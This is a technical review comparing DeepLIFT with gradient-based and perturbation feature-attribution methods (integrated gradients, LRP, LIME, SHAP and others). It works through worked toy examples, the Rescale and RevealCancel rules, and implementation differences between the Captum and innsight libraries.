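# DeepLIFT compared with gradient-based and perturbation attribution methods: faithfulness and stability across studies

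## Which methods are being compared?

DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures) explains a single output of a neural network. It compares that output with the network's output on a neutral input, called the reference, and divides the difference into scores for the input's features, such as the pixels of an image, the letters of a DNA sequence or the columns of a table. Several other methods also score features, and they often give different scores for the same prediction. Researchers therefore test the methods for faithfulness (how well the scores reflect what the network computes) and stability (how little the scores change when the input changes slightly and the prediction stays the same).

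A Stanford genomics group developed DeepLIFT. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) described a first version, and *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) revised it. The group said that DeepLIFT's scores, unlike those of gradient methods, would stay informative where the gradient is zero. They also said it would need only one backward pass through the network, whereas perturbation methods need a new forward pass for each perturbation.

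### Attributions and references

An attribution assigns each input feature a score for its contribution to one output of a model. For an image, each pixel gets a score, and a heatmap displays the scores over the image. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) computed attributions for a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. The scores were concentrated on a few pixels that looked like lesions. They were negative inside each lesion and positive around its edge, so the researchers concluded that the network responds to the boundary.

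Attribution works the same way for a table row. In an invented example, a network outputs an insurance premium of 900 for one applicant and 600 for a reference applicant. An attribution method might assign +350 to missed payments, +50 to debt and −100 to income. These scores add up to 300, the difference between the two premiums. They apply only to this applicant and describe the model's arithmetic, so they don't show that missed payments cause claims.

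Asking how much a feature contributed means asking what the output would have been without it. Sundararajan and colleagues compare this with everyday blame, where people judge a cause by imagining its absence. Most networks can't run with a feature missing, so a reference input, which many papers call the baseline, is used to represent its absence.

The choice of reference input depends on the data. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference that carries no signal and gives a network score near zero, such as a black image for object recognition or an all-zero word vector for text. For DNA, Shrikumar and colleagues used either the background frequencies of the four letters or shuffled copies of the sequence. They advise users to ask, "what am I interested in measuring differences against?"

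The choice of reference changes the attributions. In an example from *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), the model is $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ and the input is $(1,1)$. With the reference $(0,0)$, integrated gradients (defined below) gives each feature ½. With $(1,0)$, it gives the first feature 0 and the second 1, because only the second differs from the reference. Both results are correct for their references. Similarly, when the reference is a black image, a method that multiplies by the difference from the reference gives black pixels zero credit, even when the object to be recognized is black.

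### Methods that work backward from the output

A small network from Shrikumar and colleagues helps to tell the methods apart. It has two inputs and computes

$$h=\max(0,\;1-x_1-x_2),\qquad y=1-h.$$

The $\max(0,\cdot)$ step is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a common building block that leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Here $y$ is like an alarm that either of two smoke detectors, $x_1$ and $x_2$, can set off. The alarm is at 0 when both detectors are at 0, and at 1 when both are at 1. The question is how much of that 1 to attribute to each detector.

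**Saliency** is the gradient of the output with respect to each input, usually as an absolute value:

$$\phi_i=\left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|.$$

Computing the gradient takes one forward pass, which computes the output from the input, and one backward pass, which applies the chain rule from the output down to the inputs and yields every partial derivative at once. It needs no reference. In the alarm network, the gradient is zero for both detectors because the ReLU is off at $(1,1)$ and a small change in either input does not change the output. The gradient can also understate an input's effect where the function is not perfectly flat. Sarpong and Commey give the example of $f(x)=1-e^{-5x}$, which rises from 0 to 0.993 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 but has a gradient of only 0.034 at $x=1$.

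**Gradient × input** keeps the sign of the gradient and multiplies it by the value of the feature:

$$\phi_i=x_i\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Gradient × input takes the same compute as the bare gradient. The product is a linear estimate of how much the output would fall if the feature were set to zero, so zero is the method's implicit reference. On images it gives sharper maps than the bare gradient, although Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) caution in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* that some of the sharpness may come from the photograph itself. The method still assigns zero to any feature whose gradient is zero, as in the alarm example.

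**Integrated gradients** (IG), which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, deals with flat regions by not relying on the gradient at the end point. It averages the gradient along the straight path from the reference $x'$ to the input $x$ and multiplies by the difference between them:

$$\phi_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

For the alarm, both detectors rise together from 0 to 1. Each partial derivative is 1 during the first half of the path, while the output climbs, and 0 during the second half, while the output is flat. Each detector therefore gets the average, ½, and the two scores add up to the full change in output. IG has this property, called summation-to-delta or completeness, for any network whose gradient can be integrated along the path. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over $K$ points, each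 of which takes a forward and a backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were enough to bring the sum within 5% of the integral, but they used 100 to 1,000 on a translation network because it was so nonlinear.

**Layer-wise relevance propagation** (LRP) is a family of rules that redistribute the output score backward through the layers. The network's score becomes the "relevance" $r$ of the output unit, and each unit $j$ then passes its relevance down to the units $i$ that feed it, in proportion to what each one sent up. In the most common version, the ε rule, this reads

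$$r_i=\sum_j\frac{w_{ji}x_i}{\sum_{i'}w_{ji'}x_{i'}+b_j+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\cdot)}\;r_j,$$

where $w_{ji}$ is the weight from $i$ to $j$, $b_j$ is the constant (bias) term of unit $j$, and the small $\varepsilon$, which takes the sign of the rest of the denominator, prevents division by zero. One forward and one backward pass suffice. Other versions favor positive contributions or use different rules at different depths, so a result for "LRP" holds only for the rule that the study used. In the alarm network the ε rule again gives the detectors nothing: $h$ is 0 at the input $(1,1)$, so it sent nothing up to $y$, and the constant term takes all the relevance.

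DeepLIFT also works backward layer by layer, but it passes down the difference from the reference. It needs one extra forward pass to record how each unit behaves on the reference input, and that pass can be reused as long as the reference stays the same. In the alarm example, it assigns ½ to each detector, as IG does.

### Methods that change the input

The remaining methods are perturbation methods, which alter the input, run the network again and record how the output changes. They need only the network's inputs and outputs, so they work on any model, including those without gradients.

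**Occlusion** removes a feature or region and records the change in output:

$$\phi_i=f(x)-f(x\text{ with feature }i\text{ at its reference value}).$$

Occlusion needs one forward pass for the original input and one for each feature, or 10,001 passes for a 100 × 100 image taken pixel by pixel. Covering a patch of pixels at once saves time, but the patch size then affects the result. Ancona and colleagues slid grey squares of several sizes over one image, and only the larger squares brought out the main subject. The alarm is an extreme case, because switching off either detector alone leaves the alarm on and gives both a score of zero, while a patch that covers the pair gets a score of 1. Occlusion therefore gives misleading scores in flat regions, as gradients do, and Shrikumar and colleagues used this to argue for DeepLIFT over both.

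**LIME** (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes many altered copies of the input at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, learn a simple model that imitates the network in the neighborhood of one input. For images the features are usually superpixels, patches of similar neighboring pixels, and a mask $z$ of ones and zeros marks which patches stay and which give way to an average of their surroundings. LIME then fits a linear model $g(z)=\phi_0+\sum_i\phi_i z_i$ by minimizing

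$$\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(x_z)-g(z)\big)^2+\Omega(g),$$

where $x_z$ is the masked input, $\pi_x$ gives more weight to copies close to the original, and $\Omega$ penalizes models with many nonzero coefficients. The coefficients $\phi_i$ are the attributions. With $M$ masks the cost is $M$ forward passes and a regression. Because the masks are a random sample, the scores carry sampling error, one of the sources of uncertainty that *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines.

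LIME's scores depend a good deal on how wide a neighborhood it considers. The alarm has only four masks, with outputs 0, 1, 1 and 1. If all four count equally and there is no penalty, least squares gives each detector ½. If the weights favor masks close to the original input, the mask with both detectors off hardly counts, and both scores shrink toward zero. Sundararajan and colleagues made the general objection that nothing guarantees the region LIME explores extends beyond the flat part of the function.

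**SHAP** (SHapley Additive exPlanations) borrows its scores from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a team's winnings among its players. Let $v(S)$ be the network's output when the features in the set $S$ have their actual values and the rest have reference values. With $d$ features in a set $N$, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

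The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ in a random order, so the formula gives the average change in output from adding $i$, over all orders. In the alarm network, adding the first detector raises the output by 1, and adding the second leaves it unchanged. Each detector comes first in half of the orders, so each gets an attribution of ½.

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) proved that, once one defines what a missing feature means, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The scores add up to the output minus the reference output; a missing feature gets zero; and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before to every combination of the others. The proof is a good argument for Shapley values only if one wants all three conditions. For the function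 $\min(x_1,x_2)$, with reference $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$, the Shapley value gives each feature ½, while IG gives everything to $x_1$, which limits the output. Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced IG, called the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

The exact calculation needs the network's output on all $2^d$ combinations, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's sampling version, replaces it with a regression like LIME's, without the penalty and with weights that the theory dictates:

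$$\pi(z)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z|}\,|z|\,(d-|z|)},$$

where $|z|$ is the number of features that the mask keeps. With ten features, a mask that keeps one of them weighs 70 times as much as a mask that keeps five. The empty and the full mask get infinite weight, which forces the scores to sum correctly. Over all masks the regression returns the exact Shapley values; over a sample of $M$ masks it returns an estimate, for $M$ forward passes per reference. (Sarpong and Commey's list of costs multiplies this by $d$, but the regression needs only one evaluation per mask.) Both versions feed the network mixtures of input and reference that may look like nothing in its training data. A faster relative for deep networks, DeepSHAP, is built on DeepLIFT.

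| Method | Reference | Forward passes | Backward passes | Scores of the two detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | none | 1 | 1 | 0, 0 |
| Gradient × input | zero, built in | 1 | 1 | 0, 0 |
| Integrated gradients | user's choice | $K$, often 20–300 | $K$ | ½, ½ |
| LRP (ε rule) | zero, built in | 1 | 1 | 0, 0 |
| DeepLIFT | user's choice | 2 | 1 | ½, ½ |
| Occlusion | replacement value | $d+1$ | 0 | 0, 0 |
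| LIME | replacement value | $M$ | 0 | between 0 and ½ each, depending on the weights |
| Exact Shapley values | background value | $2^d$ | 0 | ½, ½ |
| KernelSHAP | background value | $M$ | 0 | ½, ½ |

### Sensitivity and contribution

The zeros in the last column do not all have the same standing. Gradient × input tries to measure a contribution and misses it. Saliency gives a correct answer to another question, and Ancona and colleagues explain the difference with an example about money. A model predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments:

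$$C=1.05\,x_1+10\,x_2,\qquad x_1=100{,}000,\quad x_2=1{,}000.$$

The gradient is 1.05 for the first investment and 10 for the second. An extra dollar would return more in the second, so saliency ranks it first. But the first investment contributes 105,000 of the predicted 115,000, and the second contributes 10,000 (misprinted in the paper as 1,000). Ranking by contribution therefore puts the first investment ahead, by a factor of more than ten.

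Ancona and colleagues call the first kind of score local and the second global. They say the two converge only when the model is linear, but in their own linear example the two scores rank the inputs in opposite orders. In a linear model, the methods for measuring contribution do agree with one another. With a reference of zero, gradient × input, IG, LRP, DeepLIFT and occlusion all return 105,000 and 10,000 in this example.

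The methods can give different attributions for nonlinear functions because each multiplies the change in a feature by a different slope. Gradient × input uses the slope at the input. IG averages the slope as all the features move together from the reference to the input, while occlusion averages it as one feature moves alone. DeepLIFT calculates the slope by combining the changes at each unit of the network.

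Saliency shows which features would change the output most if nudged slightly, which is useful for altering a prediction, for instance by finding the smallest change that fools the network. DeepLIFT shows how much each feature contributes to the difference between the output and the reference output. Because the methods measure different things, a disagreement between them is not evidence that either is wrong. A test that replaces features with reference values and records the drop in output measures what DeepLIFT is designed to estimate, so a poor result for saliency is only weak evidence about the quality of the gradient. Ancona and colleagues left saliency out of their comparison for a related reason: its absolute values cannot show whether a feature counts for or against a class. Gradient × input is a fairer comparison because it needs no more computation than saliency and is intended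 for the same task as DeepLIFT.

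## How does DeepLIFT compute its scores, and when do they match other methods?

DeepLIFT works backward from the output, dividing the difference between the input run and the reference run among the units of each layer. How to divide it is obvious at linear steps but not at nonlinear ones, for which Shrikumar and colleagues offer two rules, Rescale and RevealCancel. These rules can give quite different scores for the same prediction.

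### Differences, multipliers and the chain rule

Suppose a unit has the value $t$ on the input and $t^0$ on the reference. Its difference from reference is $\Delta t=t-t^0$. DeepLIFT gives each unit $x_i$ that feeds $t$ a contribution $C_{\Delta x_i\Delta t}$ and requires that

$$\sum_i C_{\Delta x_i\Delta t}=\Delta t.$$

This is summation-to-delta again, but DeepLIFT imposes it at every unit, not only between the input features and the final output.

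Dividing a contribution by the change that produced it gives a multiplier:

$$m_{x\to t}=\frac{C_{\Delta x\Delta t}}{\Delta x}.$$

A multiplier is a kind of slope. The gradient is the slope for an infinitely small step away from the input, while a multiplier covers the whole step from the reference to the input. If a layer of hidden units $y_j$ lies between the input $x_i$ and the output $z$, DeepLIFT multiplies the slopes along each route and adds up the routes:

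$$m_{x_i\to z}=\sum_j m_{x_i\to y_j}\,m_{y_j\to z}.$$

Ordinary backpropagation combines partial derivatives in the same way, so a single backward pass yields the multipliers of all the inputs. The score of an input is its multiplier times $\Delta x_i$, and the scores still add up correctly:

$$\sum_i m_{x_i\to z}\,\Delta x_i=\sum_j m_{y_j\to z}\sum_i m_{x_i\to y_j}\,\Delta x_i=\sum_j m_{y_j\to z}\,\Delta y_j=\Delta z.$$

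The same argument applies to any number of layers. It shows what the scores add up to, but how that total is divided among the features depends on the rules for the individual steps.

### The Linear and Rescale rules

A linear step, such as a convolutional or fully connected layer before its activation, computes $y=b+\sum_i w_ix_i$. The bias $b$ is the same in both runs, so it cancels in the difference, leaving $\Delta y=\sum_i w_i\Delta x_i$. The Linear rule therefore uses the weight as the multiplier, $m=w_i$. DeepLIFT never assigns a score to a bias, whereas LRP's ε rule assigned all the relevance in the alarm network to the bias.

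An activation such as ReLU, tanh or the sigmoid takes one input, so the whole change in its output belongs to that input. The Rescale rule divides one change by the other:

$$m_{x\to y}=\frac{\Delta y}{\Delta x}=\frac{f(x)-f(x^0)}{x-x^0}.$$

When $x$ is very close to $x^0$, computing the ratio means dividing one tiny number by another. DeepLIFT then uses the ordinary gradient instead, which the ratio approaches as $x$ gets closer to $x^0$.

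These two rules are enough to score the alarm network, $y=1-\max(0,1-x_1-x_2)$, at $(1,1)$ with the reference $(0,0)$.

| Quantity | On the reference | On the input | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $z=1-x_1-x_2$ | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| $h=\max(0,z)$ | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| $y=1-h$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The multiplier from either detector to $z$ is the weight, −1. From $z$ to $h$ the Rescale rule gives $(-1)/(-2)=½$, and from $h$ to $y$ the weight is −1 again. The product is

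$$(-1)\times\tfrac12\times(-1)=\tfrac12.$$

Each detector changed by 1, so DeepLIFT gives each a score of ½. Integrated gradients and Shapley values also give ½, whereas saliency and single-feature occlusion give 0.

The agreement with Shapley values depends on the symmetry of this example. If the second detector reads 3 instead of 1, then $\Delta z=-4$ and the multiplier from $z$ to $h$ falls to ¼. The Rescale rule then gives the detectors ¼ and ¾, as IG does, because both methods divide the change in proportion to how much each detector changes $z$. Shapley values stay at ½ each, since either detector alone would set off the alarm.

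Rescale also avoids sudden jumps in the scores. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a single ReLU with a bias of −10, so that $y=\max(0,x-10)$, and a reference input of 0. At $x=9.99$, the output and gradient × input are both 0. At $x=10.01$, the output is only 0.01, but gradient × input assigns 10.01 to $x$ and −10 to the bias. DeepLIFT gives $x$ a score of 0.01, which equals the change in the output from its reference value.

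### The RevealCancel rule

The Rescale rule uses only the net change in a unit's input, which can hide features that push in opposite directions. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate this with the smaller of two numbers, which a network can compute with one ReLU:

$$\min(x_1,x_2)=x_1-\max(0,\;x_1-x_2).$$

With input $(5,3)$ and reference $(0,0)$, the ReLU receives +5 from $x_1$ and −3 from $x_2$, a net change of 2. Its output also changes by 2, so the Rescale multiplier is 1, and the contributions to the ReLU's output are +5 and −3. Since the network subtracts that output from $x_1$, the final scores are $5-5=0$ for $x_1$ and $0-(-3)=3$ for $x_2$.

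IG also gives all the credit to the smaller number. Shapley values give each feature 1.5, because changing either feature first leaves the minimum at 0, and then changing the other raises it to 3.

RevealCancel keeps the positive and negative parts of the change separate, as $\Delta x^+$ and $\Delta x^-$. It measures the effect of each part twice, once with the other part absent and once with it present, and takes the average:

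$$\Delta y^+=\tfrac12\big[f(x^0+\Delta x^+)-f(x^0)\big]+\tfrac12\big[f(x^0+\Delta x^-+\Delta x^+)-f(x^0+\Delta x^-)\big],$$

$$\Delta y^-=\tfrac12\big[f(x^0+\Delta x^-)-f(x^0)\big]+\tfrac12\big[f(x^0+\Delta x^++\Delta x^-)-f(x^0+\Delta x^+)\big].$$

$\Delta y^+$ and $\Delta y^-$ are the Shapley values for a game with two players, the positive part $\Delta x^+$ and the negative part $\Delta x^-$. Each part has its own multiplier, $\Delta y^+/\Delta x^+$ or $\Delta y^-/\Delta x^-$.

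In the example, $\Delta x^+=5$ and $\Delta x^-=-3$. The positive part raises the ReLU's output by 5 alone and by 2 with the negative part present, so the average is $\Delta y^+=3.5$. The negative part has no effect alone and lowers the output by 3 with the positive part present, so the average is $\Delta y^-=-1.5$. Dividing each $\Delta y$ by its $\Delta x$ gives multipliers of 0.7 and 0.5. The scores are $5-0.7\times5=1.5$ for $x_1$ and $0.5\times3=1.5$ for $x_2$, which match the Shapley values.

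To support this, the Linear rule adds each feature's weighted change to the positive or negative part of the next unit's change, according to its sign. If a hidden unit's positive and negative parts cancel to a total change of zero, the rule passes half the weight to each side, so the features behind both parts can still receive credit.

RevealCancel approximates Shapley values but does not always match them exactly. When the alarm's detectors read 1 and 3, their contributions have the same sign, so RevealCancel groups them together and gives them ¼ and ¾, as Rescale does.

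RevealCancel can also give features nonzero scores when a unit's output has not changed. Suppose a unit computes $\max(0,x-4)$, where $x$ is 0 on the reference and two features change it by +5 and −3. The net change of 2 is below the threshold, so the unit stays off and Rescale scores both features 0. RevealCancel scores them +0.5 and −0.5, because the positive change alone would have turned the unit on. If changes below the threshold are just noise, the Rescale scores are preferable. Shrikumar and colleagues found a mixture of the two rules less noisy than pure RevealCancel in their DNA simulation, although Rescale did worse than RevealCancel on handwritten digits.

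### Rescale as backpropagation with averaged slopes

Ancona and colleagues rewrote the Rescale rule so that they could compare it directly with the other backward methods. In a network of linear steps and activations, the gradient of the output with respect to an input is a sum over all the paths that connect them. Each path contributes the product of its weights and the slopes of its activations. Replacing those slopes with some other quantity $g$ gives a modified gradient:

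$$\frac{\partial^{g}f}{\partial x_i}=\sum_{\text{paths}}\Big(\prod w\Big)\Big(\prod g(z)\Big).$$

For an activation $a(z)$, whose input is $z^0$ in the reference run, the methods differ as follows.

| Method | Slope at each activation | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | $a'(z)$ | $x_i$ |
| LRP (ε rule) | $a(z)/z$ | $x_i$ |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | $\big(a(z)-a(z^0)\big)/(z-z^0)$ | $x_i-x_i^0$ |

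LRP's ε rule equals gradient × input in any network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, if one ignores the small $\varepsilon$, because a ReLU's $a(z)/z$ and its gradient are both 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. DeepLIFT-Rescale with a zero reference equals LRP's ε rule if the network has no biases and every activation passes through the origin, as ReLU and tanh do. Every hidden unit is then 0 in the reference run, so the DeepLIFT slope reduces to $a(z)/z$.

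A ReLU network with no biases and a zero reference meets both sets of conditions, so all three methods give the same scores. Integrated gradients gives the same scores too, because scaling the input up from zero never switches a ReLU on or off, so the gradient stays constant along the path.

Most trained networks have biases. Koenen and Wright (2023), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, omit the no-bias condition when they summarize the equivalence, but it matters in the alarm network. That network uses a ReLU and a zero reference, but because its hidden unit has a bias of 1, DeepLIFT gives ½ while gradient × input and LRP's ε rule give 0.

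The activation function matters even more for LRP. The sigmoid equals 0.5 at $z=0$, so at $z=0.01$ the LRP slope $a(z)/z$ is about 50, while the gradient and the DeepLIFT slope with $z^0=0$ are both about 0.25. LRP's ε rule and DeepLIFT can therefore produce very different scores on a sigmoid network, even though they would produce the same scores on a bias-free ReLU network.

IG averages the gradient of the whole network along the path, while DeepLIFT's Rescale rule averages the slope at each activation separately and then multiplies the averages. With one layer of activations followed by a linear output, the two methods give identical results, because the input of each hidden unit changes linearly from $z^0$ to $z$ and its average slope along the path is therefore $\big(a(z)-a(z^0)\big)/(z-z^0)$. In deeper networks the results can differ, because the average of a product need not equal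 the product of the averages.

### How close are the methods in practice?

Ancona and colleagues measured the differences with a property they call Sensitivity-$n$. An attribution method has this property if, for every set $S$ of $n$ features, the scores in the set add up to the change in output on setting those features to zero:

$$\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i=f(x)-f(x_{[S=0]}).$$

When $n$ is the total number of features, Sensitivity-$n$ is summation-to-delta with a zero reference. When $n=1$, it is the definition of single-feature occlusion.

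Ancona and colleagues proved that none of the methods they compared can satisfy Sensitivity-$n$ for every $n$ unless the model is linear. In the alarm example, resetting either detector alone changes nothing, so Sensitivity-1 requires both scores to be 0, but Sensitivity-2 requires them to add up to 1 because resetting both detectors changes the output by 1. No pair of scores can meet both requirements, because one number per feature can't describe how the features interact.

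Since perfect scores are impossible, Ancona and colleagues (2017) measured how close each method comes to them. They took about 1,000 inputs per dataset and varied $n$ from one feature to about 80% of the features. For each input and each $n$, they drew 100 random sets of $n$ features and calculated the correlation between the summed scores and the actual changes in output. Random sets let them compare the methods without assuming that neighboring features belong together.

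They tested several kinds of network:

- On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they used a fully connected network and a convolutional network, each with four activation functions. Test accuracy ranged from 97.9% to 99.1%.
- On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they used a convolutional network with 80.5% accuracy.
- On 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs, they used Inception V3, a much larger convolutional network that classified 95.9% of them correctly.
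- On IMDB film reviews, they used a shallow fully connected network and a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which reads the words in sequence. Both reached 87.3%.

Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT-Rescale tracked IG closely in all of these except the LSTM, where gates multiply signals together and the version of DeepLIFT they tested has no suitable rule. They concluded that DeepLIFT is usually a good approximation of IG and faster to compute.

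Occlusion by definition had the highest correlation for very small sets, but its correlation fell steadily as the sets grew. LRP's ε rule matched gradient × input in the ReLU networks and failed with sigmoid and softplus, a smooth approximation of ReLU. On the shallow review network, all the methods agreed, with near-maximum correlation at nearly every $n$. That network behaved almost linearly, with each word adding its own effect largely regardless of the words around it.

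Agreement between DeepLIFT and IG doesn't show that either is accurate. On Inception V3, all the backward methods were poor at predicting whether a feature raised or lowered the output. Two methods can also have similar correlation curves without giving every feature the same score, since different sets of scores can predict random removals equally well. Ancona and colleagues tested only the Rescale rule, so their results don't cover RevealCancel, which scores features differently from IG on $\min(5,3)$.

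The formulas and the experiments both suggest that DeepLIFT-Rescale and IG should usually give similar scores on an ordinary feed-forward network, if they use the same reference and explain the same output. If a study reports a large gap between them, a likely cause is a difference in settings, such as different references or too few steps for IG. A gap between DeepLIFT and gradient × input is less surprising if the network has biases or saturated units, or if the reference is nonzero. A gap between DeepLIFT and LRP may come from the LRP rule.

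### Can identical networks get different scores?

Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. They call the property it lacks implementation invariance: if two networks produce the same output for every possible input, an attribution method should score their inputs identically. Their counterexample is a pair of small networks:

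$$F=\max\big(0,\;\max(0,x_1)-1-\max(0,x_2)\big),$$

$$G=\max\big(0,\;\max(0,x_1-1)-\max(0,x_2)\big).$$

The values inside the outer ReLUs differ only when $x_1<1$, and then both networks output 0. At the input $(3,1)$, which is compared with the reference $(0,0)$, both networks output 1.

In $F$, the value inside the outer ReLU rises from −1 to 1 while the output rises from 0 to 1, so the multiplier is ½ and the Rescale scores are 1.5 and −0.5. In $G$, the output of the ReLU that takes $x_1-1$ rises from 0 to 2 as $x_1$ rises by 3, which gives a slope of ⅔. The outer ReLU has a slope of 1, so the scores are 2 and −1. IG gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks.

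The difference arises because Rescale compares only the end points. On the straight path from reference to input, the value inside the outer ReLU of $G$ first falls below zero and then rises to 1, so the ReLU is active for only half of the path. IG includes the inactive half in its average, while Rescale compares 0 at the start with 1 at the end and uses a slope of 1 throughout. Ordinary gradients avoid this problem because they follow the chain rule exactly, which slopes over a finite step do not.

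RevealCancel happens to give 1.5 and −0.5 for both $F$ and $G$, but it isn't invariant either. For $\max(0,x_1+x_2-x_3)$ at $(1,3,2)$ with a zero reference, it gives 0.75, 2.25 and −1 if one layer adds all three terms. If an earlier linear layer first computes $x_2-x_3$, the scores become 1, 3 and −2, because the later layer receives that difference as a single positive change.

Sundararajan and colleagues worry that two equivalent networks could get different attributions only because training started from different random weights. In the main reply, Ancona and colleagues accept that the chain rule fails for averaged slopes, but their experiments suggest that the error is usually small, since DeepLIFT stays close to IG, which gives equivalent networks the same attributions.

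That answer is reasonable for networks like the ones they tested, though in giving it they concede the principle. Scores that depend on a network's internal steps tell the user little about how the network works, because a list of input scores doesn't show which step changed them. This weakens the argument that scores should depend on those steps when the aim is to learn how the network works.

DeepLIFT can give different scores for the same function depending on how a programmer writes the model. Captum, a library of attribution methods from Meta, has separate rules for one-input activations and for operations on two inputs. Under the formulas in Captum's source code, the inputs to $\min(5,3)$ get scores of 1.5 and 1.5 if the model calls the built-in minimum function, but 0 and 3 if it computes the minimum with ReLU.

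### DeepSHAP and the maximum function

Lundberg and Lee noticed that DeepLIFT's way of passing multipliers backward could also approximate Shapley values, and they called the resulting method Deep SHAP. It first finds the Shapley values of small components whose solution is known exactly, such as a linear layer, a one-input activation or a maximum. Dividing each Shapley value by the input's difference from its expected value gives a multiplier,

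$$m_{x_j\to f}=\frac{\phi_j(f,x)}{x_j-E[x_j]},$$

and DeepLIFT's chain rule combines the multipliers of the components. The result approximates the Shapley values of the whole network on the assumption that the features are independent and the network is close to linear.

For an activation with one input, the Shapley value is the whole change in output, so the multiplier is the same as in the Rescale rule. DeepSHAP therefore still gives 0 and 3 for the ReLU version of $\min(5,3)$ with the reference $(0,0)$, although the exact Shapley values are 1.5 each, so its name can make it seem more accurate than it is.

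Lundberg and Lee described the reference as the expected input. Current versions usually run DeepLIFT against many references and average the scores, which is a different calculation. Suppose the alarm has two references, $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, and the input is again $(1,1)$. Both scores are ½ against the first reference and 0 against the second, so each averages ¼. Against the average reference, $(½,½)$, both scores are 0 because the alarm is already fully on there. The averaged scores still add up to the output minus the average output on the references.

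Shrikumar and colleagues left open how best to pass credit through a maximum, which many image networks use to pool neighboring units. Following the gradient gives all the credit to the largest input. In 2017, Lundberg and Lee tested the alternative by asking 52 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to divide credit for a group's earnings. They told participants that three men had answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly and that the group had earned $1 for each correct answer by its best scorer, or $5 in total.

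The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. The first man adds $5 if he comes before the second and $1 if he comes after him, for an average of $3. Lundberg and Lee found that the most common human answer agreed much better with SHAP than with DeepLIFT.

The study shows how people divide money in a story they fully understand, but it doesn't test whether the scores reflect what a trained network computes. Ancona and colleagues warn that people tend to favor explanations that fit their expectations, even when another explanation is closer to the network's behavior. The study does support the Shapley treatment of a maximum as more intuitive for readers who want a runner-up to get some credit.

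### Which settings change the scores?

The rule, the reference and the choice of output can each change DeepLIFT's scores while the network and the input stay the same.

What a reference of zero means depends on how the pixels are scaled. In Shrikumar and colleagues' digit images, zero is the background. Ancona and colleagues rescaled their digits from −1 (background) to 1 (pen stroke), so their zero reference is a uniform image halfway between the two. Their background pixels therefore differ from the reference and can receive credit, unlike those in Shrikumar and colleagues' images.

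DeepLIFT can score each feature's contribution to a probability or to a logit, the value that goes into the final sigmoid or softmax. Shrikumar and colleagues recommend the logit, because a probability can't rise much once it is close to 1. Suppose the logit is $x_1+x_2$, and both features are 0 in the reference, where the sigmoid gives a probability of 0.5. At $(50,0)$ the probability is almost 1, and the features' scores for the probability are about 0.5 and 0. At $(100,100)$ the probability is still almost 1, but each feature now scores about 0.25, so the score of $x_1$ has halved even though its contribution to the logit has doubled.

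Logits need a correction when a softmax compares several classes. A feature that raises every logit by 2 leaves all the probabilities unchanged, but it gets a score of 2 for each class. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest subtracting the feature's mean contribution over the $n$ classes:

$$C'_{\Delta x\Delta c_i}=C_{\Delta x\Delta c_i}-\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}C_{\Delta x\Delta c_j}.$$

The feature in this example then correctly gets 0.

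Some of these choices depend on the software package. According to its documentation, Captum's *DeepLift* supports only the Rescale rule, with RevealCancel planned for a later release. The documentation also describes the scores as comparable in quality to IG's and much faster to compute, which is in line with Ancona and colleagues' findings, but it gives no measurements. Koenen and Wright's R package, innsight, includes both rules.

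| Setting | Captum | innsight (Koenen and Wright) |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for activations | Rescale only | Rescale by default, RevealCancel as an option |
| Default reference | zero | zero |
| Output explained | whatever the model returns | value before the final activation, by default |
| Max pooling | credit goes to the largest input | the same by default, or treated as average pooling |

If a classifier ends in a softmax, Captum explains a probability by default, while innsight explains a logit. A researcher could therefore get different scores from the two packages even when both use the Rescale rule and a zero reference.

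Captum also handles a maximum in two ways. For inputs of 5 and 4 with zero references, its formulas give scores of 3 and 2 if the model calls the two-input maximum function, but 5 and 0 if it uses max pooling. According to a comment in the source code, the two-input rule is the one used by DeepExplainer, the SHAP library's tool for deep networks. So whether Captum applies Lundberg and Lee's treatment of a maximum depends on how the programmer wrote the model.

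Other packages differ in further ways. PyHealth, a library for medical prediction models, applies Rescale to simple activations and ordinary gradients to everything else. *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations*, by the developer of the DNA-model toolkit tangermeme, compares tangermeme's DeepSHAP function with Captum's. Both average over references, but only tangermeme multiplies the result by the observed sequence by default, which removes the scores for letters not present. For DeepSHAP, innsight uses at most 100 references unless the user raises the limit.

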